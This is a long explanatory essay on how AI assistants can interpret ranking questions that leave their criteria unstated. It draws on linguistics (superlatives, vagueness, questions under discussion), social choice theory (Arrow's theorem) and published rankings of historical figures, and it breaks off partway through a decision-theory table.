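# How AI assistants should answer ranking and list questions that do not state their criteria

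## What does a question such as "the most important X" leave out?

A ranking request asks for the items that stand highest in some group, such as the largest countries, the best laptops or the most important novels. People now put many of these requests to AI assistants. The request "List the ten most important people in history" is easy to understand, but two careful people could answer it with lists that share few names. Neither would be wrong, because the request leaves out several things that the answer depends on. Researchers call such a request underspecified.

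### The gaps in one request

The biggest gap is the criterion, the respect in which one compares the candidates. Importance might mean influence on later events, originality, moral example or plain fame. Michael Hart, who published a well-known ranking of a hundred people in 1978, chose influence, and put Muhammad first, Isaac Newton second and Jesus third. Eom, Aragón and colleagues (2014), in *Interactions of cultures and top people of Wikipedia*, worked from the links between Wikipedia articles instead. They ranked people in 24 language editions by two measures: PageRank, which gives an article a high score when other high-scoring articles link to it, and 2DRank, which also requires the article to link out to many others. Averaged over the 24 editions, the PageRank list begins with Carl Linnaeus, Jesus and Aristotle, and the 2DRank list with Adolf Hitler, Michael Jackson and Madonna, according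 to *Google matrix analysis of directed networks* (2014). The articles and the links are the same in both cases. (Linnaeus probably owes his place to the many articles on plants and animals that link to the man who devised their naming system. Even an exactly defined measure can sit some way from what anyone means by importance.)

An asker who cares about more than one criterion also needs weights, numbers that set how much each criterion counts. If c₁(x) and c₂(x) are person x's scores for influence and originality, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights, the simplest overall score is w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x), and the list is the ten people with the highest scores. Raising w₂ moves Newton and Einstein up the ranking and most conquerors down.

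The question also leaves out the comparison class, the set of candidates from which the ten are chosen. This set might or might not include living people, or figures such as Moses, whose existence historians dispute. Limits on period and place narrow it further. For example, a list that starts in 1900 would exclude Confucius but not Einstein. People often assume a place without noticing. In the PageRank lists of Eom and colleagues, 56% of the top hundred in the Hindi edition were born in India, and 47% of the top hundred in the English edition were born in the United States or the United Kingdom.

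Such a question also leaves out its purpose. Often the asker will use the answer to make a decision. A teacher planning ten history lessons wants variety across periods and regions, while someone writing a pub quiz wants names that the players will recognise. The example specifies the number of names but not the length of the answer, which could be ten words or ten paragraphs. It also leaves unclear whether the order matters, since "list" could mean a strict ranking from one to ten or ten names in order of birth.

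Researchers find similar gaps in real use. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) followed three junior researchers who used an AI research agent for two weeks, and compared the first and last versions of their queries. Of the 176 cases in which the last version added something, 45% added scope, such as a period, place or population, 37% added a more exact term, and 33% added a preference, such as a criterion for the answer. The sample is very small, but the pattern is plausible. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) offers a reason: people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, even when the request still allows several reasonable readings. In other cases the asker has not decided which reading they want.

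A short query can leave a great deal unstated. For *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had three language models write follow-up questions for 1,881 queries that needed more context, and kept only the questions that all three models judged important. This left about nine questions per query. Human annotators checked a sample and considered roughly 76% of the questions important. The researchers' test for a follow-up question was whether knowing the missing detail would change the answer, which is a sensible test for gaps in general.

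### What a superlative needs

"Most important" is a superlative. To interpret a superlative, a reader has to identify a comparison set, a property, a direction (most or least) and a rank, according to *Superlatives in Context* (Pyatkin, Webber and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's opening example, Tom goes fishing at a lake with his friends and catches "the largest fish". The property is size, and the comparison set is the fish that Tom and his friends caught at the lake, which the reader can infer only from the earlier sentence about the trip. Of the 3,146 superlatives that Pyatkin and colleagues annotated, about 42% had some implicit element of this kind. The share was about 56% in dialogues and 30% in Wikipedia articles, which suggests that people leave more unsaid when they talk than when they write for strangers.

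In conversation, listeners recover much of the missing information from what linguists call the question under discussion, the often unspoken question that the speakers are trying to settle at that moment. In a seminar on the history of medicine, listeners understand "the most important people" without further explanation. The first message to an assistant often has no conversation before it, so the assistant has much less to go on.

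Tom's friends can check the size of a fish with a ruler. In the running example, "importance" fills the same slot in the scheme as size, so the sentence looks complete, but naming the property does not settle how to measure it.

### Ambiguous, underspecified and subjective requests

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) defines underspecification broadly. A query is underspecified if the words the user typed, q, do not determine the user's goal, θ, so that the probability distribution Pr(θ | q) covers more than one goal. This definition includes three situations that call for different remedies.

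An ambiguous request has several meanings. "What is a transformer?" could be about an electrical device or a type of neural network, and one word from the user can show which is meant. A request is underspecified in the narrower sense when information is missing, as in "what's the capital?" without a country. The answer to a subjective request depends on values. Two people may agree on every fact about Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein and still disagree about which was the greater philosopher.

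Superlative requests are often both underspecified and subjective. Malaviya and colleagues found about 19% of the queries in five benchmarks subjective and 18% incomplete. They classified "What is the best team in the league?" as both, because the user has not named the league and "best" is a matter of opinion. In the running example, the user could state the purpose and the period in a sentence, but the answer would still depend on value judgments. Even with "influence" as the agreed criterion, someone has to decide how to divide the credit for a joint achievement. Hart split the credit for Christianity between Jesus and Paul, which helped to put Muhammad above both, and a reader who accepts his criterion can still reject that split.

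In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) make a finer division, into four types of underspecified question. The title is a real question from a standard test set, and it does not specify which championship, what "richest" measures or at what date. The answer key lists Manchester City, but OpenAI's GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which has played in the Championship, the second tier of English football. The running example fits at least three of the four types.

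| Type | Example from Huang and colleagues | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing necessary components | "what's the capital?" (of which country?) | Important to whom, or for what? |
| Undetermined lexicons or references | When did "the Giants" last reach the playoffs? (the football or the baseball team?) | Hardly a problem, though "history" can also mean the school subject |
| Undetermined perspective or granularity | When did the First World War break out? (politically or militarily?) | Since the invention of writing, or since the first humans? |
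| Undetermined standard or preference | The "best smartwatches available in 2023" (best by what standard?) | What makes a person important? |

"Undetermined standard or preference" is the type that matters most for ranking requests. *Who won the last elections?* (Huang, 2025), the thesis behind the paper, connects it with what linguists call vagueness. Unlike an ambiguous word, which has a short list of meanings, a vague word has a standard that can fall anywhere along a scale. In an example Huang takes from the linguist Christopher Kennedy, coffee at $20 a pound is expensive by most standards and coffee at $1.50 is not, but people find it hard to say whether coffee at $9.25 is expensive. Such a word may have unlimited possible readings, so an assistant cannot go through them all. Huang also stresses that one question can belong to several types.

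In an experiment in the 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues had one language model rewrite underspecified questions to make them complete, and had another answer them. On questions from the test set that includes the football example, GPT-4o's score for overlap with the answer key rose from 37% to 57%. The rewriting model could see the key, so this is an upper limit on what better wording could achieve. Still, the result suggests that many of the wrong answers came from information missing from the questions rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. A question about the ten most important people can't be repaired this way, because it has no answer key to guide the rewriting.

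### Superlatives with a conventional measure

Many superlatives cause no trouble because they have a conventional measure. "What are the ten largest countries?" could be about population or economic output, but by convention it is about area, and an assistant that ranks by area without comment will satisfy nearly everyone. It still has to choose between total area, by which Canada ranks second, and land area, by which it ranks fourth. This is a case of undetermined perspective, where the alternatives are few and definite and anyone can look up the figures. "Richest club" is harder because revenue, market value and the owner's fortune are all measurable and none is clearly the standard measure, while "most important" has no conventional measure.

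*What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examined 369,837 queries and recorded separately whether each one lacked specificity, contained words with several meanings, was subjective or used a superlative. It then measured how often GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave false answers to paraphrases of each query. Queries that lacked specificity had 2.4 times the odds of being in a higher risk category, while queries with superlatives had slightly lower odds (0.9 times). The queries came from test sets with answer keys, where a superlative usually has a factual answer, so superlatives seem to do little harm when the measure is clear. The result does not cover requests like the running example, where an answer can contain no false statements and still use a criterion that the asker never had in mind.

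### Four ways to respond

An assistant that receives the running example has four basic options.

An assistant can give a silent default, an answer that adopts one reading of the question without saying so: "The ten most important people in history are Muhammad, Isaac Newton, Jesus, the Buddha, Confucius, Paul the Apostle, Cai Lun, Johannes Gutenberg, Christopher Columbus and Albert Einstein." This is the top ten from Michael Hart's book *The 100*, and a user who did not know the book could not tell that the list ranks people by influence.

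With a stated default, the assistant also chooses one reading of the question, but it says which one so that the user can correct it. For example, it might say, "Taking 'important' to mean influence on how people have lived since, I would list Muhammad, Newton, Jesus and these seven others."

A conditional answer gives different results for different criteria: "For religious influence I would start with Jesus and Muhammad, for science with Newton and Einstein, and for technology with Cai Lun and Gutenberg." Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to reply this way, pairing each interpretation with its own answer. They allow at most five interpretations and suggest that clarifying questions may work better beyond that. In the two datasets they used for training, the ambiguous questions had between two and three valid answers on average.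 With an open-ended word such as "important", the assistant still has to set a default by choosing which few criteria to show.

Finally, the assistant can ask which reading the user meant: "Do you want the people who changed the most lives, or the ones a history course would expect you to know?" Whether to ask depends on the value of information, which is how much learning something before acting is expected to improve the outcome. If both answers would lead to nearly the same list, the question has little value.

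Other researchers classify replies slightly differently. Wen and colleagues sort them into "Unaware", "Assume" and "Ask", which correspond to the silent default, the stated default and the clarifying question. Herlihy and colleagues do not separate silent from stated defaults, but they have a category for conditional answers ("hedge"). They also distinguish asking up to three questions from asking more, which they call interrogation.

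An assistant can also combine these options. *How do you Converse with an Analytical Chatbot?* (2022), a set of design principles for chatbots that answer questions about data, recommends that the chatbot explain how it interpreted an underspecified request and ask for help only if it cannot settle on an interpretation. In the running example, a combined reply might give ten names by influence, state that criterion in the first line, and end by asking whether the list is for a particular period or purpose. The user can then use the list immediately and ignore the question.

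## Why do reasonable criteria give different rankings?

### From "tall" to "most important"

Linguists call "tall" a gradable adjective because people can be more or less tall. Like "expensive" in the coffee example, it applies to anything that reaches a standard on a scale. The standard depends on the comparison class, so a man can be tall for a man but short for a basketball player. *Towards a Grammar of Vagueness* (Kennedy, 2004) examines how context affects these standards and argues that they come in distinct types. For instance, any water on a towel makes it wet, but the height that makes a person tall varies with context.

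A superlative compares candidates with each other, not with a fixed standard. The tallest child in a class need not be tall, only taller than the others. *Universals in superlative semantics* (Coppock, Bogal-Allbritten and Nouri-Hosseini, 2020) defines the superlative roughly as having a gradable property "to a uniquely high extent" among the members of a comparison class. So people who disagree about who was most important disagree about the order of the candidates, and uncertainty about where "important" begins cannot explain their disagreement.

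A list of ten complicates the definition a little, since ten people cannot each be the single most important. *Best Regards*, a paper on plural comparison, starts from this puzzle, using the example "Mount Everest and K2 are the highest mountains". The natural reading of the running example is that everyone on the list outranks everyone off it. On that reading, the order within the ten doesn't affect whether the list is correct, and the hard decision is between the tenth person and the eleventh.

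"Tall" measures only height, but many adjectives have several dimensions. Sassoon (2013), in *A Typology of Multidimensional Adjectives*, contrasts "long" with "healthy". "Long" can describe time or space, but nobody uses it for both at once. "Healthy" covers many respects together, and it makes sense to ask "healthy in what respect?" Linguists sometimes disagree about which kind a word is. Kennedy has suggested that "large", said of a city, measures either population or sprawl. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, reply that a speaker can also use it to cover both.

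"Important" seems to work like "healthy" and not like "long", where an assistant would only have to find out which meaning the user had in mind. People say that Newton mattered more for science and Muhammad for religion, and they still argue about which of them was more important overall. To make sense of "overall", D'Ambrosio and Hedden add an aggregation function to the meaning of such adjectives, which is a rule that combines the candidates' positions on each dimension into one ordering. In their example, the dimensions of "athletic" are speed, agility and endurance, and the rule determines how far a fast sprinter with poor endurance falls behind a good all-rounder. For "important", the dimensions are the criteria, and a set of weights is one kind of aggregation function.

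Adjectives may differ in how they combine criteria. Sassoon's *The Double Nature of Negative Antonymy* proposes that a healthy person has to be healthy in every relevant respect, while one illness is enough to make a person sick. If so, "healthy except for high blood pressure" should sound fine, because it names an exception to a generalisation, and "sick except for normal blood pressure" should sound odd. Sassoon asked people to rate how natural such phrases sounded. Across 18 pairs of opposites, phrases with "except" averaged 5.3 out of 7 after positive adjectives and 3.9 after negative ones. Some of this gap arises because the raters also scored the negative adjectives slightly lower on their own (5.7 against 6.2).

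Neither rule suits importance very well. People count Einstein as important even though he neither founded a religion nor won a war. D'Ambrosio and Hedden also object to extending the rule for "healthy" to comparisons. If "at least as healthy" required doing at least as well in every respect, neither of two people would count as healthier when each did better than the other in some respect. Most people who compare historical figures seem to do something closer to weighing different respects against each other.

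### Four candidates, three criteria

The table below gives four candidates' scores out of ten on three criteria, such as influence, originality and moral example. Each of the last three columns gives the candidates' totals under a different set of weights. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, for example, A's total is 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2.

| Candidate | Scores | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
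|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 5, 4 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| B | 6, 8, 5 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| C | 5, 6, 9 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| D | 4, 4, 3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Order | | A, B, C, D | B, C, A, D | C, B, A, D |

The scores have not changed, yet each of A, B and C comes first once. Each of the six possible orders of these three results from some choice of weights. Choosing equal weights is no more neutral than choosing any others, and here it puts C first.

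D comes last under every set of weights because it scores below each of the others on every criterion. The top three are therefore always A, B and C, though their order depends on the weights. D'Ambrosio and Hedden call a comparison determinately true if it holds under every aggregation function that the context allows, determinately false if it holds under none, and neither if it holds under only some. "B is more important than D" is determinately true, and "A is more important than B" is neither. In the running example, "Newton was more important than a former mayor of Sacramento" is presumably determinately true, while "Newton was more important than Muhammad" isn't.

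Partial information about the weights can determine part of the ranking. If criterion 1 has at least 60% of the weight, A comes first however the rest is divided between the other two criteria, although B and C can still change places. A user who says only that influence matters far more than anything else may therefore have given enough information to determine the top of the list.

### Three lists of great figures

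The same is largely true of real rankings of historical figures. Michael Hart made his own estimates of influence, counting effects on other people's everyday lives as well as on history. His weights can be partly inferred from his arguments for each person.

The Wikipedia rankings by Eom and colleagues replace the author's judgment with a calculation, but the calculation also involves choices. To combine 24 language editions, they gave 100 points to the first person on each edition's list, 99 to the second and so on down to one, then ranked people by their total. Each edition counts equally, whatever its size or number of readers. *Google matrix analysis of directed networks* describes a PageRank score as reflecting how "popular or known" a page is. 2DRank is stricter because it uses the worse of an article's positions for incoming and outgoing links. An article ranked 3rd on one measure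 and 900th on the other counts as 900th. This resembles the rule for "healthy", where one failing is enough to spoil the result.

A third ranking comes from the Pantheon dataset, which Yu, Ronen and colleagues (2015) describe in *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies*. It covers the 11,341 people who had articles in more than 25 language editions of Wikipedia in May 2013. Its Historical Popularity Index is

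HPI = ln L + ln L* + log₄ A + ln v − ln CV

Here L is the number of language editions with an article on the person, and L* is an adjusted number that is lower when most page views come from a few languages. A is the number of years since the person's birth, and v is the number of page views outside the English edition. CV measures how unevenly the views are spread over time, so a short burst of fame lowers the score. People born less than 70 years before 2013 lose up to ten points, and someone born 35 years before loses five.

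The formula's weights are implicit. Yu and colleagues used base 4 for the logarithm of age because a natural logarithm would have let age dominate the index. With base 4, being born ten times as long ago raises a person's score as much as having about 5.3 times the page views. With a natural logarithm, it would raise the score as much as having ten times the page views. Both versions are reasonable, but they would rank Confucius and Einstein slightly differently.

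| List | What puts a person high | Names shared with Hart's hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Hart | Influence on history and daily life, in one author's judgment | |
| PageRank, 24 editions | Links from other prominent articles | 43 |
| 2DRank, 24 editions | Many links in both directions | 26 |
| Pantheon | Lasting readership in many languages | 43 |

Eom and colleagues found that the PageRank top hundred shares 43 names with Hart's list and 44 with Pantheon's, and that Hart's and Pantheon's lists share 43. Any two of the three lists therefore differ in more than half of their names. The overlaps are still far larger than chance would produce, since two sets of a hundred drawn at random from the roughly 1.1 million biographical articles behind the PageRank list would almost certainly share nobody.

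The two Wikipedia lists agree with each other hardly better than either agrees with Hart's, though both use data from the first half of 2013 and measure something like fame. They differ because one counts the links that editors make and the other counts the pages that readers open. The choice of measure also affects which kinds of people appear. An average edition's top hundred includes about five women by PageRank and ten by 2DRank, which favours singers and artists. In the English edition, the 2DRank list shares only four names with Hart's.

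Perhaps historical importance is unusually hard to define. When researchers ranked universities by PageRank in the English Wikipedia, 75% of the top hundred also appeared in the Shanghai ranking, a well-known league table. Universities are more alike than prophets and physicists are, and people who rank them may have more similar criteria in mind.

Yu and colleagues offer some evidence that their list is the best measure of the three. They compared popularity with records of achievement in tennis, swimming, car racing and chess, and found high correlations. This supports using popularity to rank athletes, but there is no comparable record for founders of religions. They also acknowledge that Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male, Western and highly educated, and that a dataset of individuals omits most of what teams achieve. Requiring articles in many languages reduces the bias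 towards English but has other odd effects. For example, the dataset has over a thousand soccer players but only one American football player, O. J. Simpson, whose worldwide fame does not come only from football. The lists of great figures that AI assistants write must involve similar choices, even when nobody has written down a formula.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

One way to avoid choosing weights is to compare the candidates in pairs on each criterion and rank one above the other if it does better on more criteria. With the scores in the example, B beats both A and C by two criteria to one, C beats A by the same margin, and all three beat D. The resulting ranking is B, C, A, D.

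Changing one score can leave this method without a winner. If A's score on criterion 3 rises from 4 to 6, A beats B on criteria 1 and 3, B beats C on criteria 1 and 2, and C beats A on criteria 2 and 3. Each option then loses to another. This is Condorcet's paradox, long known from the study of elections.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem is about combining voters' preferences, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden adapt it to the dimensions of an adjective. If there are at least three candidates and a finite number of criteria, no method of combination can meet all of these conditions:

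- It uses only the order of the candidates on each criterion, and ignores how far apart they are.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles, though ties are allowed.
- It works for every possible combination of scores.
- If one candidate beats another on every criterion, it also beats that candidate overall.
- The order of any two candidates depends only on how those two do, and not on anyone else.
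- No single criterion always decides the result.

Majority voting breaks the second condition, as the cycle shows. The points system of Eom and colleagues never produces a cycle, but it breaks the fifth condition. Suppose that one edition ranks Jesus just above Linnaeus. If Napoleon moves from below both to between them, Linnaeus loses a point and Jesus does not, although nothing about either has changed. If their overall totals were close, that lost point could change which of them ranks higher overall.

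An overall ranking on several criteria can make sense, although people sometimes take Arrow's theorem to rule this out. The theorem does not apply to a weighted sum, which breaks the first condition by using the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. A weighted sum satisfies the other five conditions as long as at least two criteria have positive weights. The theorem is also about methods that must work for every possible set of scores, so it does not show that any particular comparison is impossible. For example, D is last under any method that satisfies the fourth condition.

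Weighted sums need a common unit, which the theorem's first condition forbids. The weights can be interpreted only if we know what a point on each scale is worth. For example, C wins with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 when criterion 1 is scored out of 10. If criterion 1 is scored out of 100 instead, so that A's 9 becomes 90, and the weights stay the same, A wins with 21.4, and B and C tie at 16.6.

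This is difficult for historical figures. Ranking Newton against Columbus requires judging whether Newton's lead in originality is bigger than Columbus's lead in, say, effects on migration. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think such comparisons can be meaningful, and give the example of comparing a gain in cardiovascular fitness with an improvement in cholesterol. People make rough judgments of this kind about history, but without a common unit of measurement.

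One can avoid the problem of units by raising each score to a power, which serves as its weight, and multiplying the results. Changing the unit of one criterion then multiplies every candidate's total by the same number, so the order stays the same. But this method works only if no score can be negative, so it suits dimensions such as length and mass better than moral example, on which Hitler would presumably score below zero.

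D'Ambrosio and Hedden also consider giving up the second condition and accepting an incomplete ranking. One candidate would count as at least as important as another only if it did at least as well on every criterion. In the example, this puts A, B and C above D but leaves those three unranked against each other. They suspect that this approach leaves far more unranked than ordinary speakers do. They are also unconvinced by the best-known argument for majority voting, Kenneth May's 1952 theorem, because it assumes that all criteria count the same. Fairness is a reason to count voters equally, but that reason doesn't apply to criteria.

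They prefer to allow scores whose gaps can be compared. This avoids Arrow's result but leaves infinitely many possible sets of weights, and ordinary usage does not determine which set is correct. They conclude that words like "healthier" are often vague. On this account, a better dictionary definition could not make "more important" precise.

### Does the question have a right answer?

Two people might agree on every fact and still disagree about whether Muhammad or Newton was the most important person in history. Some arguments of this kind are partly about facts. For example, Hart ranked Cai Lun seventh for inventing paper, but archaeologists have since found paper that predates him, which is a reason to move him down on Hart's own criterion.

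Linguists call this faultless disagreement. Sassoon describes it in *Restricted Quantification over Tastes* as denying what a speaker said without challenging the speaker's opinion. Most of the research is about words such as "tasty" and "fun", and linguists have several competing explanations for the phenomenon.

Contextualists hold that the speaker's situation supplies the missing standard. On this view, the first person means "most important for its influence on people's lives", the second means "most important for human knowledge", and both may be right. This account fits requests quite well. If a user is planning a course on the history of science, a list is correct if it meets the course's standard. The account also implies that when a user has no standard in mind and the conversation doesn't supply one, the question is incomplete.

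Contextualism is less able to explain how people use "No" to disagree about taste. Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, illustrates this with two dialogues. If John says "I'm a doctor" and Mary replies "No, I'm not a doctor", her "No" is bizarre because her claim does not conflict with his. If John says the chili is tasty and Mary replies "No, the chili is not tasty", her reply is natural. Yet if "tasty" means "tasty to the speaker", the two dialogues have the same structure and should sound equally odd.

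A contextualist could answer that both speakers refer to a group's standard. Lasersohn considers this too, with the example of a roller coaster that John enjoys and Mary doesn't. If "fun" meant fun for most of the group, John could prove Mary wrong with a survey, but surely he couldn't. A survey of historians would be stronger evidence about importance, since historians know things that other people don't. But someone who favours Newton could accept that most historians would choose Muhammad and still think they give science too little weight.

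Lasersohn's own solution is relativism. The two speakers make opposite claims about a single proposition, and its truth depends on whose perspective one takes. "Muhammad was the most important person in history" would be true relative to one person's weights and false relative to another's, so one can answer "No" to the other without either being mistaken. Lasersohn deliberately confines the theory to words such as "fun" and leaves "good" and "beautiful" open, so applying it to "important" takes it further than he does. In the philosopher John MacFarlane's version, a claim's truth depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. On this view, if an assistant gives Hart's top ten to a user who cares mainly about originality, the list is false as that user assesses it, even if it was true by Hart's standards.

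Relativism accounts for the contradiction, but if each speaker is right from their own perspective, it is puzzling that they keep arguing. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) offer a good explanation in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*. They argue that many such disputes are metalinguistic negotiations, in which people use a word differently and each tacitly recommends their own use. In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie taste the same chili, and Oscar calls it spicy while Callie says it isn't. They agree on how it tastes, but in a kitchen the label "spicy" affects whether anyone adds more chili powder, so it is worth arguing over.

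Plunkett and Sundell also discuss an example about a ranking, which they take from the philosopher Peter Ludlow. Callers to a sports radio programme argued about whether a list of the greatest athletes of the 20th century should include Secretariat, a racehorse. Everyone knew how fast Secretariat was and which races he had won. Plunkett and Sundell think the callers were really disputing whether "athlete" should cover animals, and that they cared because being on the list is a form of praise.

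This explanation works well for two teachers choosing ten people for a history course. If one says "Muhammad" and the other "Newton", each is proposing a standard for the course. Once they say so, they can settle much of the disagreement about the names by looking things up, and they can discuss directly what the course is for. It is less clear that the explanation works for everyone. Many people who argue about Muhammad and Newton would insist that they are talking about the two men, not about a word. Plunkett and Sundell reply that speakers can be wrong about how their own language works. That is true, but one could defend almost any theory that way.

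Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, makes the more basic objection that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. One of Plunkett and Sundell's own examples suggests that it is not sufficient: people argue about whether Missouri is in the Midwest, though little of value depends on the answer. In a later paper, *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Plunkett and Sundell stress that their main conclusion does not require a complete theory. They want to show that we can't infer that people mean the same thing by their words just because they really disagree, and for that their analysis only has to be a serious possibility. If they are right, the natural "No" in the chili dialogue is weaker evidence for relativism than it first appears.

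D'Ambrosio and Hedden would describe the whole dispute as ordinary vagueness, in which each speaker makes a vague word precise in a different way. Their framework allows that one set of weights is correct but nobody can know which. If so, the running example would have a single right answer, but knowing this would not help anyone find it.

A user who asks an assistant for ten names usually has no rival list to defend, so these theories may have no dispute to explain. One of Plunkett and Sundell's examples still applies. At a party where everyone can see the physicist Richard Feynman, a newcomer asks what counts as tall locally, and someone answers, "Well, around here, Feynman is tall." The newcomer can already see Feynman's height, so what they learn is how people there use "tall". A list of important people can work the same way for a user who already knows the people on it. That user might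 notice that Hart's top ten has an inventor and an explorer but no artists, and guess at the standard. But a user who has never heard of Cai Lun will take his place on the list as information about him.

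## How do people work out which ranking a speaker wants?

Someone who hears the running example usually knows the context too, which can make it unnecessary to ask what "important" means. If a pupil says it to a teacher while planning an essay on whether individuals or social forces shape history, the teacher will probably suggest people who changed a great deal, perhaps including Cai Lun. If a quiz-setter says it to a friend while writing a round in which teams try to name all ten people on a list, the friend will suggest people the teams have heard of and leave Cai Lun out.

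### Grice's cooperative principle

The philosopher Paul Grice thought that listeners work out what speakers mean by assuming that they are cooperating. His cooperative principle, presented in lectures in 1967, says that people should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. He divided it into maxims of Quantity (give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more), Quality (be truthful), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear). Listeners who expect speakers to follow these maxims can infer things that nobody said. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The driver infers that the garage is probably open, since otherwise the remark would be useless.

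The same maxims lead to different answers for the pupil and the quiz-setter. The pupil needs reasons as well as the ten names, but a paragraph on each name would be too much for the quiz-setter, who needs only the names for an answer sheet.

In *Information structure in discourse* (2012), the linguist Craige Roberts argues that such maxims follow from what rational people would do, given the goals of a conversation and the limits of human attention, rather than from rules of language. This helps explain why they depend so heavily on purpose. But Grice gave no procedure for finding out what the purpose is, and that is the hard part of the running example.

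### Questions as partitions

In the 1980s Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof gave a precise account of what counts as a complete answer. They start from the set of possible worlds, meaning all the ways that things might be. A question divides this set into cells, and two worlds belong to the same cell if the question has the same complete answer in both. For a question of the form "Who is P?", this gives a simple condition:

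w and v share a cell if and only if {x : x is P in w} = {x : x is P in v}

If only Ann and Bob could be sick, "Who is sick?" has four cells: both, only Ann, only Bob and neither. A complete answer picks out one cell, and a partial answer rules out at least one. "Ann is sick" is partial because it leaves two cells open.

If there are a hundred candidates and the order of the names doesn't matter, the running example has about 17 trillion cells, one for each possible set of ten. "Newton is on the list" is a partial answer that rules out nine tenths of them.

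This works only if "one of the ten most important people" already picks out definite people in each world. The cells depend on who affected whom if importance means influence, and on who has heard of whom if it means fame. The sentence fits either partition, so the account describes a complete answer only once someone has chosen the criterion, and it treats the pupil and the quiz-setter alike.

The best answer depends on context even when the criterion is clear. The linguist Robert van Rooy's *Questioning to resolve decision problems* (2003) collects examples from earlier work. A passenger about to step off a plane knows where she is if she can say "Helsinki", but the same answer would worry a taxi driver dropping her off. When a politician asks who has been attending an institute's talks, the director can say "linguists and psychologists", but a researcher in the field would expect narrower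 specialities. At a party, the best answer to "Who is Muhammad Ali?" may be to point at him, but in a quiz it is that he was a heavyweight boxing champion, even if he is in the room.

### The question under discussion

Roberts also uses partitions, but places each question within a larger conversation. She treats conversation as a cooperative game with two kinds of move, questions and assertions. The players keep track of the questions they have agreed to answer and of their common ground, which is the set of propositions they all act as if they accept.

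These questions form a stack, with the newest on top, and the top question is the one under discussion. In Roberts's example, Hilary and Robin may each have eaten bagels, tofu or both. The speakers begin with "Who ate what?", add "What did Hilary eat?" and then add "Did Hilary eat bagels?" Once they answer that last question, they remove it and ask whether Hilary ate tofu. The two answers settle what Hilary ate, so they remove that question too and turn to Robin. They also remove a question if it proves unanswerable.

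A question can be added to the stack only if a complete answer to it, combined with the common ground, would at least partly answer the questions below it. In the running example, this condition largely determines the criterion. The pupil's stack has "Do individuals shape history?" at the bottom and "Who are the ten most important people?" on top. If "important" meant "famous", a complete answer would tell the pupil little about whether individuals shape history, so the teacher can reject that reading. The quiz-setter's stack has something like "Which names could the teams come up with?" at the bottom, so the condition allows the reading about fame and rules out the one about influence.

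Roberts also defines relevance by the question on top of the stack. An assertion is relevant if it gives at least a partial answer, and a question is relevant if it is part of a strategy for finding one. In one of her examples, people are discussing what seafood John will eat, and someone asks whether he is allergic to clams. Given the shared belief that people avoid what they are allergic to, a "yes" rules out clams, but a "no" does not show that he will eat them. Roberts therefore assumes an unspoken question in between, about what reasons John might have for not eating clams. "Is this for a quiz?" works similarly. A "yes" does not rule out Cai Lun by itself, but it does if both speakers assume that quiz teams have not heard of him.

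Speakers usually leave much of the stack unspoken, so listeners have to reconstruct it. One clue is stress, which Roberts argues carries information in English about the larger question a speaker is pursuing. If the pupil stresses "people" in "the most important people in history", the teacher can guess that the pupil has just been considering the most important events. Stress on "history" suggests a contrast with people alive today. Typed requests normally lack this information.

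The theory also covers questions whose askers already know the answer. Roberts holds that the point of a question is to add its answer to the common ground, which need not mean informing the asker. When the quiz-setter reads the question out, the teams have to work out who is on the answer sheet rather than decide who was important.

Some relevant answers fail Roberts's test, however. Agha and Warstadt (2020) give the example of someone who asks "Should we cancel the picnic?" and gets the reply "If it rains". The reply is plainly relevant, but it rules out neither "yes" nor "no". They point out that a reply to a yes-or-no question passes the test only if it settles the question completely. The objection matters for rankings because someone asked "Was Newton more important than Muhammad?" might well reply "If you mean for science". A theory on which this reply is irrelevant can't explain why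 conditional answers are often so natural.

### Answers that help with a decision

Roberts notes that goals outside the conversation guide which questions people ask, but she does not calculate which answer would serve a goal best. Van Rooy does. Van Rooy describes the asker's decision problem by three things: the actions they could take, how probable they think each possible world is, and how good each action would be in each world. If P(w) is the probability of world w and U(a, w) is the utility of action a in that world, the expected utility of the action is

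EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

where the sum runs over all the worlds. An answer C changes the probabilities. Writing EU(a, C) for the expected utility of a once the asker has learned C, the utility of the answer is

UV(C) = max EU(a, C) − max EU(a)

This is the expected utility of the best action after the answer, minus that of the best action before it.

Suppose an asker does not know which of three candidates, A, B and C, are on a published ranking, and all eight combinations are equally likely. A pupil who needs one person from the ranking as the main case for an essay scores 1 if the person they choose is on it and 0 if not. A quiz-setter who has to write an answer sheet scores 1 only if the sheet is right about all three candidates.

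| Answer | Utility for the pupil | Utility for the quiz-setter |
|---|---|---|
| "A is on it" | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| "A and B are on it, and C is not" | 1/2 | 7/8 |

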